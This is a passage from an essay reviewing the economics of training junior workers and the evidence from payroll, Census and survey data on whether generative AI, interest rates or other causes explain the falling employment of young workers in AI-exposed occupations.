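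An experiment with students found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterward and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found that some of the improvement from AI carried over to a task done without it, with no sign of harm. Participants did that second task immediately after the first, so the experiment cannot show whether they learned anything lasting.

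Long-term evidence is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was doing the work for them improved more slowly, except among those on the teams for the top student competitions. The study is observational, and people who are losing interest may both practice less and rely more on AI. Still, as in the experiments, using AI in place of practice was associated with less learning, while using it alongside practice was not.

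Who controls how AI is used may explain much of the disagreement. *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out that AI has tended to help novices most where it was reliable at the task or supplied expertise they lacked. The call-center assistant that raised novices' output by 30% had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it passed on their methods. Where users had to judge what to accept, the results were often worse. School students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less. An employer that wants Beck's nine-month ramp therefore has to design the work for it, as Beck recommends, by managing juniors for learning and accepting less production at first.

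A firm can gain from AI that slows a junior's learning. Suppose a junior leans on AI, produces 80 and 105 in the first two years, and then, having learned less, levels off at 120, 130 and 130. V is +14.1, compared with +9.1 for the junior who struggled more and became more skilled. The firm does better because it collects the early output for certain and would have lost many of the skilled people anyway. The loss falls on whoever would have employed the better-trained person in year six or year ten.

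### What happens to seniors' time

The cost c is the least visible number in the formula because few firms record how long seniors spend on juniors. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies Google Summer of Code, where that time is scarce. Google pays newcomers a stipend to work on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, under mentors from each project. The researchers screened the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

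Mentors used to judge newcomers by their work, but AI has made that work less informative. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked right, then discovered that the person could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an answer written by AI. Mentors responded with extra interviews and closer checking, which left less time for teaching. One organization left the program because the work exceeded its capacity. AI also saved mentors some time by helping with onboarding, coordination and a first pass over the code.

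The study did not measure hours, and a mailing list attracts people with complaints. Volunteers who mentor strangers online also have less control than a manager who interviews candidates and sits near them. But the mechanism applies to firms too. In the formula, if the faster ramp comes with an extra 10 a year of checking, V falls from +48.9 to +19.7. At about 14 a year, the faster junior is worth no more to the firm than the ordinary one, and at about 17, the firm no longer gains from hiring. None of the studies of AI and ramp time reports both the junior's gain and the senior's extra work, so nobody yet knows how much of the benefit remains.

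### Why even patient firms train too little

A patient firm with a good training program can still lose money on juniors, because they may leave and use their training at another firm. The economist Gary Becker explained this problem in *Human Capital* (1964) by separating two kinds of training. Specific training, such as learning a firm's own software, is useful only at that firm, while general training, such as learning to program or read a balance sheet, also makes a worker more valuable to other employers.

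In a fully competitive labor market, other employers would offer the trained junior a wage equal to what he or she can now produce. The firm in the example would have to match those offers from year three, so it would lose its gains in years three to five and V would be −40. No firm would hire on those terms. Becker argued that workers pay for general training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Here the junior would have to accept 40 less in the first year. If 30 of the 100 is seniors' time and overhead, pay would drop from 70 to 30. Many graduates cannot live on that and cannot borrow against a salary they have yet to earn, and a minimum wage may forbid it. Training that would benefit both sides then doesn't happen.

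Less extreme poaching also does damage. If 30% of juniors leave each year instead of 20%, V falls from +9.1 to −6.8. The firms that train best may also lose the most people. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide (2026) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues at a Fortune 500 company. Young engineers there who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to be hired away into better jobs.

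Some firms still pay for general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), offered an explanation and tested it on data from Germany, where firms train large numbers of apprentices in skills that other employers can use. After a few years, an employer knows which of its trainees are good, but other firms don't. A rival that can't tell them apart tends to attract the workers the first employer was happy to lose, so it offers lower wages, and the first employer can keep good workers while paying them less than they produce. In later work, Acemoglu and Pischke argued more generally that firms will pay for general training whenever wages rise more slowly than output as workers become more skilled, whether because rivals lack information, because changing jobs is costly, or because unions and pay scales hold wages together.

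In the worked example, the junior's cost stays at 100 while output climbs to 150, and the gap of 50 is the firm's entire return. Anything that narrows the gap weakens the case for hiring, and AI may be narrowing it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) finds that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the wage premium for experience has risen early in careers and fallen later on since ChatGPT's release. If the market now pays more for a worker's first few years of experience, a firm must raise its juniors' pay sooner to keep them. Paying juniors an extra 10 a year from year three would reduce V to −2.8.

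Acemoglu and Pischke's model also has two stable outcomes. Employers train a lot when few workers quit, because they keep their trainees, and train little when many quit. American workers have quit less since 2022, which should have made juniors a better investment. In the example, V is +29.9 when 10% leave each year. Poaching explains why firms train too little at any time, but it poorly explains why junior hiring fell while quits were falling, unless juniors' quits moved differently from everyone else's.

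### When AI takes the work that pays for training

Professional firms got around Becker's problem by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts pay well below that in return for training, and the billings cover the cost of the training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate's work no longer covers that cost. The worked example shows this case in the row where AI takes over 15 of first-year output.

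Garicano and Rayo model this argument in *Training in the Age of AI* and find that AI does not always reduce junior hiring. AI raises the floor, the level of knowledge below which it does the work as well as a person. It can also raise the ceiling, the amount a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. The effect on junior hiring depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the floor, which they call the expertise leverage ratio. If a trained graduate produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, the junior's career is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

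A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose an apprentice earns nothing for T years and then graduates able to produce X a year. The apprentice can quit at any time and earn whatever they can already produce, so the master teaches slowly enough that waiting for X is always as good as leaving. The most the apprentice can produce after t years is then X·e^(−r(T−t)), where r is the discount rate. This starts at X·e^(−rT) and grows at rate r. Discounting cancels the growth, so each year is worth X·e^(−rT) to the master and the whole apprenticeship is worth T·X·e^(−rT). A longer apprenticeship adds years but lowers the starting output. The best length for the master is T = 1/r, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%, and the apprentice then starts out producing X/e, about 37% of X.

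If AI can do only work worth less than 37% of X, the master's best plan is still available, and a higher ceiling makes it more profitable. If AI can do more than that, the master has to bring the apprentice above the floor immediately, and the period of cheap labor gets shorter. A floor at 50% of X shortens the apprenticeship to about seven years and reduces the master's return by only 6%. A floor at 80% shortens it to a little over two years and reduces the return by more than half. A career can therefore survive a ratio below e, but the profit depends on how far below e the ratio has fallen and on how much the firm spends on hiring and teaching.

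Rayo, a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, told Kellogg Insight in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that the outcome depends on whether the ceiling, what trained people produce with AI, rises faster than the floor, what AI produces alone. The article suggests that firms could track the ratio of the two, but neither it nor the model's abstract estimates that ratio for any real occupation. The gap may be wide where errors are hard to spot. Brookings, a US think tank, notes that consultants who used AI on a task beyond its ability followed confident wrong answers because they lacked the expertise to see the mistakes. If the floor keeps rising faster than the ceiling, Rayo fears that each generation will pass on less than it received.

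*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) draws on interviews with eight computing students and recent graduates and six senior engineers in South Korea, where leading technology companies have largely stopped their open recruitment of junior engineers. Seniors used to hand small bug fixes and routine features to juniors, but now tend to do them themselves with AI. Those tasks also taught juniors to find their way around a large system. The juniors interviewed had not yet started work, and the researchers found them through their own contacts, so the interviews show how the change might happen but not how often it does.

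In Ide's model, the damage instead lies in who learns from whom. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people cannot write it down and can learn it only by working alongside someone who has it. Production needs several novices per expert, so the best experts can employ all the novices, and the weaker experts train nobody. Skill grows from one generation to the next because every novice learns from one of the best experts.

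Ide uses illustrative numbers to show how automation interferes with this. At first each active expert needs 1.7 novices, so the top 59% of experts (1 divided by 1.7) train the entire next generation, and output grows by about 30% per generation. Then machines take over some of the routine tasks, and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. The displaced novices go to work for less skilled experts, so the top 83% now do the training. Output immediately jumps by 68%, because machines do the tasks better and more experts can produce. But growth drops to about 10% per generation, because more novices learn from weaker mentors. Three generations later, output is level with what it would have been without automation, and after that it falls further behind.

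In this example, all the novices still have jobs. Automation can reduce the supply of top experts without lowering junior employment, and a count of entry-level hires would not show this. The market does not correct the problem because novices who would gladly pay to work beside the best mentors have no money, and wages cannot go below zero. They can offer only their labor, which machines have made less valuable. Ide sees a sign of the same limit in the acceptance rates of elite firms, which are 0.6% at McKinsey and 1% at Boston Consulting Group, though such firms also reject people to select the most able.

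The conclusion reverses if automation lets experts take on more projects. A partner who needs fewer juniors on each deal but runs twice as many deals may train more people. Whether that happens depends on how much supervision AI saves, and checking AI's work takes time too. Ide thinks the early evidence favors displacement. He cites reports that graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and older research in other settings showing that a worse first job has lasting effects. For example, economists who finished their doctorates in weak years started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years. Ide chose the model's numbers to show the mechanism, not to forecast growth, and the resulting growth figures depend on novices copying their mentors exactly and on the best experts being far better than the average.

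### IBM's bet on juniors

If rivals underinvest in juniors, a firm that keeps hiring them should be able to recruit good people cheaply and have experienced staff when others run short. IBM has made this argument most publicly. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced at a conference in New York that IBM would triple its US entry-level hiring that year. Fortune (2026) reported her saying that the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that doubled down on entry-level hiring now. IBM also rewrote its job descriptions for software developers and other junior roles. In terms of the formula, it changed juniors' tasks so that first-year output would not fall when AI took over the old ones.

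In July 2026 IBM's shares fell about 25%, their steepest drop in 58 years, after disappointing preliminary second-quarter results. IBM could have quietly dropped its hiring plan to protect near-term earnings, but it reaffirmed the plan days after the drop, according to People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss*. LaMoreaux had argued earlier in the year that without entry-level hires there would be no talent pipeline in three to five years. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that automation had freed money for other areas and that the company's total employment had gone up.

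The number of juniors IBM has hired is unknown. IBM declined to give figures when it announced the plan, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, and the July report contains none. Tripling a small intake could still leave it below its level a few years earlier. Krishna's remark about total employment covers more than 275,000 people in 170 countries. IBM also sells AI systems to other employers, so it benefits from the message that AI and junior jobs can grow together. By LaMoreaux's estimate, the return on the 2026 recruits will not be visible until 2029 at the earliest.

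## Payroll records and jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied what employers in general have done with junior jobs, using records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Unlike job adverts or online profiles, payroll records show whom a firm paid each month, along with each person's job title and year of birth. The August 2026 revision of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, covers records through June 2026.

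Firms regularly join and leave ADP, so a count of all employees in its records would jump whenever it gained a large customer. The panel therefore includes only firms with records for every month since January 2021, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It overrepresents manufacturers and large firms, has hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees, and excludes firms that opened or closed after January 2021. These differences may explain why employment in the panel grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US nonfarm payrolls.

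ADP matches each job title to one of the government's standard occupations. The study then ranks the occupations with an index published in 2024 by Eloundou and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the tasks in each one. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks scores 0.5 if a model alone could halve the time for three of them and a model with extra software could do so for four more. Hand laborers and hotel housekeepers are in the lowest fifth, and registered nurses and truck drivers are in the middle.

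### The 19% shortfall

Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the panel in November 2022, about 570 were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and 430 were in the other three. By June 2026, employment in this age group had fallen about 11% in the exposed occupations, to 507, and grown about 10% in the others, to 473. If the exposed group had also grown 10%, it would number 627, which is 120 more than it does, so it is 19% short of that level. Total employment at these ages fell only about 2%, so most of the change was a shift from exposed jobs to less exposed ones.

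The authors prefer this calculation because it needs no statistical model, although it depends on where they divide exposed jobs from less exposed ones. Their results by occupation suggest that they chose the right dividing line. Employment of young workers grew about as fast in the second and third fifths as in the least exposed fifth, but it fell behind by 15 percentage points in the fourth and 18 in the most exposed. Moving the line one fifth higher or lower would mix growing and shrinking occupations and would probably produce a smaller shortfall.

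Movement between the groups makes the 19% harder to interpret. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a nursing assistant lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. If 20 of the original 1,000 people had moved this way, then without those moves the exposed group would have 527 people and the comparison group 453, and the shortfall would be 12% instead of 19%. The shortfall therefore measures the gap between the two groups, which can be much larger than the overall loss of jobs among young people.

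In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues led with a different figure, a 13% relative decline, and in November they led with 16%. Both figures came from regressions that compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a firm that cut young staff equally across those jobs did not add to the result. The 19% figure comes from a simple calculation, so the three numbers do not form a series. That calculation gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026, so the gap widened by four points in eleven months.

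The regression results have since weakened. The authors have improved how they match ADP's job titles to occupations and now fill in missing titles from a worker's other months. With the same rules for selecting firms as in August 2025, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth has shrunk from about 11% to 5%, which could be due to chance. In the next most exposed fifth, it has grown from 10% to 12%. The authors changed their headline measure just as the old one weakened, which is a reason for some caution, though they report both.

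A smaller gap within firms suggests that part of the 19% depends on which firms young people in exposed jobs work for. Those firms may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But a software company where AI helps with nearly everyone's work might cut its whole junior intake, and the regression would remove that cut along with other firm-wide changes. The within-firm estimate may therefore miss some of AI's effect, while the simple calculation may include the effects of other causes.

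### Older workers and total employment

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% in the panel, compared with 6% for all occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused job losses across the economy so far. Young workers are less than a tenth of the panel, so even a large change in their employment barely alters the total. The Dallas Fed calculated that if every job lost by young workers in the most exposed occupations had added one person to the unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

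The gap narrows quickly with age. The figures below show the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. They come from a smaller panel of firms with records back to 2018.

| Age | Fourth fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
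| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

Among people over 30, most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Exposed occupations are probably not simply in decline, since firms kept adding people in their forties to the same kinds of job. AI replacing beginners' work could explain the pattern, but so could anything else that makes firms reluctant to train.

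### Hiring, departures and pay

The payroll records also show whether firms hired fewer young people or lost more of them. A worker who is new to a firm's payroll in a given month counts as a hire, and one who disappears from it counts as a separation. Since 2022 the yearly rates of both have fallen for all ages. Young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, so the difference in their employment came from hiring, not from firms pushing juniors out of exposed jobs faster than out of others.

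A general hiring slump could produce some of this difference even if AI had no effect. A group of 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 loses roughly 250 a year as they turn 26. In an occupation that requires a degree, nearly all the replacements have to be new hires, because few people graduate before 22. In a warehouse, some of the replacements are existing workers who turn 22. If every employer cut hiring by the same percentage, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would therefore fall faster in the graduate occupation.

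Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and make two comparisons to address it. The divergence also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees and among 18-to-21-year-olds, though the sample at those ages is small and its numbers fluctuate. Both results are good reasons to think that the age at which people start work can't explain the whole gap.

Employers seem to have adjusted the number of juniors rather than their pay. Starting salaries for young hires show no clear relationship with AI exposure. Base pay for people who stayed in their jobs grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true at every age. If demand for juniors had fallen, one would expect starting salaries to fall along with hiring. But firms may be slow to cut advertised salaries, and ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some highly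 exposed jobs.

### Automation use and what beginners know

If AI causes the gap, the gap should be larger in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate work than in those where they use it mostly to complement their work. The paper tests this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic compiles from conversations with its model, Claude. Claude itself sorts the conversations by type of use. Automation includes handing over a task and taking the result, or only passing back error messages. Complementary use includes revising the work with Claude, learning from it or asking it to check something.

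Each occupation then has separate scores for automation use, complementary use and total use. When the authors compare all three at once, occupations one standard deviation higher in automation use (a typical difference between occupations) had about 10% weaker employment growth at ages 22 to 25. The gap was about 4% at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2% at every older age. Complementary use made no clear difference for the young but was associated with about 2% faster growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

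The authors call this their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is harder to explain with a general slump than the 19% is. But the index covers one company's product, and its data don't separate use by an employer's analyst from use by a student doing homework in the same subject. The occupations that rank lowest for complementary use hardly appear in the conversations, so some of the comparison is between jobs where people use Claude and jobs where they don't. With newer releases of the index, which also cover businesses using Claude through their own software, the automation result for the youngest workers is 8%, and the pattern for complementary use in the simple charts becomes mixed.

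ADP hides its clients' names, so the researchers couldn't check which firms use AI and compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19% in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. The states with heavy Claude use may also be the ones where technology and finance firms hired too many people during the boom, so this comparison adds only a little evidence that AI caused the decline.

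The authors suggest that AI may replace beginners and not their seniors because beginners rely more on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from books. Senior workers also have tacit knowledge, which novices in Ide's model learn from experts. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for recognizing revenue, but a partner also knows which client tends to record sales early, which no textbook covers. A language model learns from text, so it should be better at the new accountant's part of the job. In Garicano and Rayo's terms, AI raises the floor fastest for codified knowledge.

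To test the idea, the authors had a small OpenAI model read 7,514 job descriptions and score, from 1 to 10, how much each job relied on codified knowledge and how much on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of older workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

The result for codified knowledge disappears once the authors adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. That isn't surprising, because their instructions to the model defined codified knowledge partly as what people learn through formal education, so the score is close to a measure of schooling. The result for tacit knowledge and experienced workers holds after the same adjustment. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI favors experience better than the claim that it replaces book learning, at least as an effect separate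 from other changes in graduate jobs.

### The gap before ChatGPT

The main weakness in the timing evidence is that young employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to less exposed ones before ChatGPT was released. In the panel that goes back to 2018, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and sent office workers home. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward.

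Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a decline caused by a pandemic boom wearing off should have stopped at the old level, but this one fell below it and continued for more than three years. That is a strong argument against the pandemic as the only cause, but it is less helpful for dating the start of AI's effect. The decline was 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or a little under 5 points a year. On average, then, the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. Two different causes may have followed one another at a similar pace, or one cause, such as a lasting change in how firms hire for office work, may have operated throughout.

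Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe their results as facts to explain, not as estimates of what AI has done. They report that the employment gap for young workers survives when they allow for interest rates and remote work, but falls by about half when they allow for education. In their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that no single study, including theirs, settles the question.

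### Census Bureau records

Lee Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* uses government data that do not depend on who buys payroll services. The data match employers' records to individual workers and give quarterly counts of employment and hires by age, industry and state. They don't include occupations, so Tucker ranks combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. This method counts a cleaner at an insurance company as exposed but may not count a programmer at a hospital.

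The results still resemble Stanford's. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the decline came from fewer hires. A few sectors dominate the exposed group, but Tucker found the same link between exposure and lower young employment across most of the economy.

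By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed industries had largely recovered because employment, its denominator, had shrunk. For example, an industry that used to hire 100 people a quarter into a young workforce of 1,000 has the same 10% rate if it now hires 88 into a workforce of 880. The 120 lost jobs have not come back, and the industry hires 12 fewer people each quarter.

Tucker also found that hires began falling immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI took over juniors' work, even though it looks like evidence for AI. The models of late 2022 could do little of a junior's job unaided, and firms need time to buy tools and reorganize. Employers who stopped hiring that quarter must have been reacting to something else, whether higher borrowing costs, the end of the hiring boom or an expectation of what AI would do later. Tucker attributes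 up to a quarter of the relative employment decline to monetary policy. Replacement by AI fits the initial drop much less well than it fits the widening gap in the Stanford data during 2025 and 2026, when models could do far more.

Another Census Bureau paper follows graduates instead of jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that among new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment has fallen by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings comes from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This helps explain the steady pay in ADP's records, because the salary for a given job may hardly change while many of the people who would have taken it earn less doing something else.

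### Comparison with 2001 and 2008

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, which generative AI could not have caused. They used the same government data as Tucker and today's ranking of industries by AI exposure. For each period they calculated a triple difference, comparing workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

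| Change in employment | 2001 downturn and aftermath | 2008–09 downturn and aftermath | Late 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Gap specific to young workers | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row is almost the same in all three periods. A gap of this size is not by itself a sign of AI, because two ordinary downturns produced one just as large. Firms in finance, technology and professional services seem to cut their young staff hard whenever they are in trouble. Young workers in these industries may be easy to do without for a while, as the cost of training juniors would suggest.

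The rest of the table shows that in the earlier episodes, employment of older workers in the exposed industries fell too, whereas since 2022 employment of 35-to-44-year-olds there has held up or grown slightly. There has also been no official recession since 2022. Meng and Chen calculated the gap for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and nearly all fell between −8.4 and +8.3. The recent figure is far outside that range. The years since 2022 therefore look like a recession for young workers in exposed industries but a normal expansion for their older colleagues. AI could cause this pattern, but so could a slump in hiring that didn't affect existing staff.

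Meng and Chen also tested whether exposure matters or only the broad sector an industry belongs to. They shuffled the "exposed" labels among industries 999 times and measured the gap each time. Almost no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one when any industry could receive the label, but about 12% did when labels could move only within a sector, such as from one kind of financial firm to another. A good part of the pattern therefore comes from the difference between white-collar sectors and the rest, and the evidence that more exposed industries did worse within a sector is weaker.

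Meng and Chen's work also complicates the claim that the decline came through hiring, because the result depends on how short jobs are counted. If they count every start and every exit, separations account for about 80% of the net job loss among young workers in exposed industries relative to the comparison groups. If they count only hires who were still in the job at the end of the quarter, and only exits from jobs that existed at its start, hires account for about 60%. Both counts give the same change in employment, because someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one separation to the first count and nothing to the second.

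The count that leaves out very short jobs seems more useful for judging whether firms are shutting out newcomers, since a six-week job is hardly the start of a career. In that count, as in Tucker and the payroll data, hiring accounted for the larger share, but exits still accounted for about 40%. Neither government series shows whether a firm dismissed the person, let a contract lapse or accepted a resignation.

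### Smaller gaps in national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison for 2022 to 2024 using the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of households that records both age and occupation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 2.2 percentage points, a gap within the margin of error. In ADP's records, the gap over the same years was 13.2 points.

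Most of the disagreement comes from one part of the economy.

| Sector | Gap in ADP | Gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |

In the office-based sectors where people worry most about AI, the survey and ADP's payroll records agree closely. They disagree about schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. Those sectors employ 24% of young workers in the survey and under 16% in ADP's panel, so the payroll figures also give them too little weight.

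Some of the survey's result is probably an artifact of how the Census Bureau weights respondents, which changed when it recently revised its method for estimating immigration. In the least exposed jobs in education, health and public administration, employment of young workers fell 12% with the new weights but rose 5% in an unweighted count of respondents. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

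Evidence from the smaller monthly survey behind the unemployment rate is equally inconclusive. Meng and Chen found almost no gap specific to young workers from ChatGPT's release to June 2025, about 2 log points, then a gap of nearly 13 from July 2025 to September 2026. The late start would fit AI replacing junior work only once the tools became good enough. However, young employment in the exposed occupations did not fall in absolute terms, and the gap came from growth elsewhere. The gap also shrinks to 2 points, which could easily be chance, when each combination of occupation and state counts equally, so the result depends on a limited number of large occupations.

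If ADP's panel is accurate for its own firms and the surveys are accurate for the country, some young people have found AI-exposed jobs at employers outside the panel. New and very small businesses are obvious candidates, since Americans have been founding companies much faster than before the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave their sample, but few of the smallest firms are ADP clients. SignalFire estimates that graduate hiring at startups has fallen, which suggests that venture-backed companies, at least, have not hired these people.

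## Interest rates, remote work and other possible causes

The 2-point and 18-point estimates of how far young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind their peers both come from comparing occupations, which differ in more than their exposure to AI. Software developers, accountants and financial analysts rank high on the exposure indexes. They also tend to work in industries that depend on cheap capital, can do much of their work from home and usually have degrees. If employers became warier of inexperienced people in such jobs for any of those reasons, payroll records would show much the same gap.

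### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Expensive credit makes firms postpone projects that pay off slowly, and firms with fewer projects need fewer recruits. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rate increases are the most plausible explanation for the losses in the Stanford payroll study. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion.

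Their main evidence is timing. They used 238 million US job adverts from Lightcast, a company that collects them from websites, and ranked occupations by the exposure index used in the Stanford study. Adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the rate rises began, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT did not come out until November. In their account, employment started falling later than adverts because firms first stopped recruiting and then shrank as people left.

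The payroll losses also came early. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and it did not release a version with security guarantees for businesses until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. AI seems unlikely to have replaced so many juniors that early.

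Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that measures of AI exposure largely reflect exposure to the business cycle. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. Since spring 2022, adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel, with junior adverts stabilizing sooner. A general hiring freeze would still shrink the youngest group of workers most, because only hiring replenishes it.

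In February 2026, Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. By that measure, the jobs most exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates than average. Construction work, by contrast, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both the more rate-sensitive half of occupations and the less sensitive half.

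Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues for the opposite purpose, because it found that monetary policy hits workers in easily automated tasks hardest. But that study dates from 2020, so its automated tasks are not the ones that language models have since made easier. Its estimates are also an imperfect guide to 2022, because they come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods producers and do not distinguish young workers from old. The Stanford test is therefore evidence against the explanation that rate rises did the same kind of damage as in the past. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a rise that followed years in which technology companies could raise money very cheaply.

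Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reported in the February note that, when they compared jobs within the same firm, the relative decline for young workers became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier losses at least partly to causes other than AI.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker estimated how employment and hiring in different industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy, then added up the effects of the surprises through 2023. Industries with high AI exposure were not particularly sensitive to them. The surprises could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, or about 3 points of a 12% decline, but they could not explain why hires dropped so suddenly after November 2022. The whole tightening could have accounted for more than a quarter of the fall, because the estimate leaves out expected rate rises, which also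 make borrowing more expensive.

Meng and Chen tried a similar test on their data, but their measure of rate sensitivity was too weak for the result to be conclusive. They also dropped the 20% of occupations most sensitive to the business cycle, and the recent gap specific to young workers in the household survey shrank from 12.7 to 9.2 log points, which could be due to chance.

The comparison is cleaner in Sweden, where the central bank first raised rates in April 2022. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues matched 4.6 million job adverts and the country's full payroll records to an index of AI exposure. Adverts fell in all exposure groups from April onward. In highly exposed occupations they fell about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and any further fall after ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from chance. The advert data alone therefore support Iscenko and Curto Millet's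 argument.

In the payroll records, by contrast, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% by the first half of 2025 relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers, while employment of workers aged 31 to 49 had hardly changed. A firm that froze all hiring because credit was expensive would not produce that result unless it froze exposed jobs hardest. The Swedish researchers found no link between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates. That strengthens the case for a separate AI effect after 2022 and makes the 12% fall in adverts harder to blame on rates alone. The end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to that fall.

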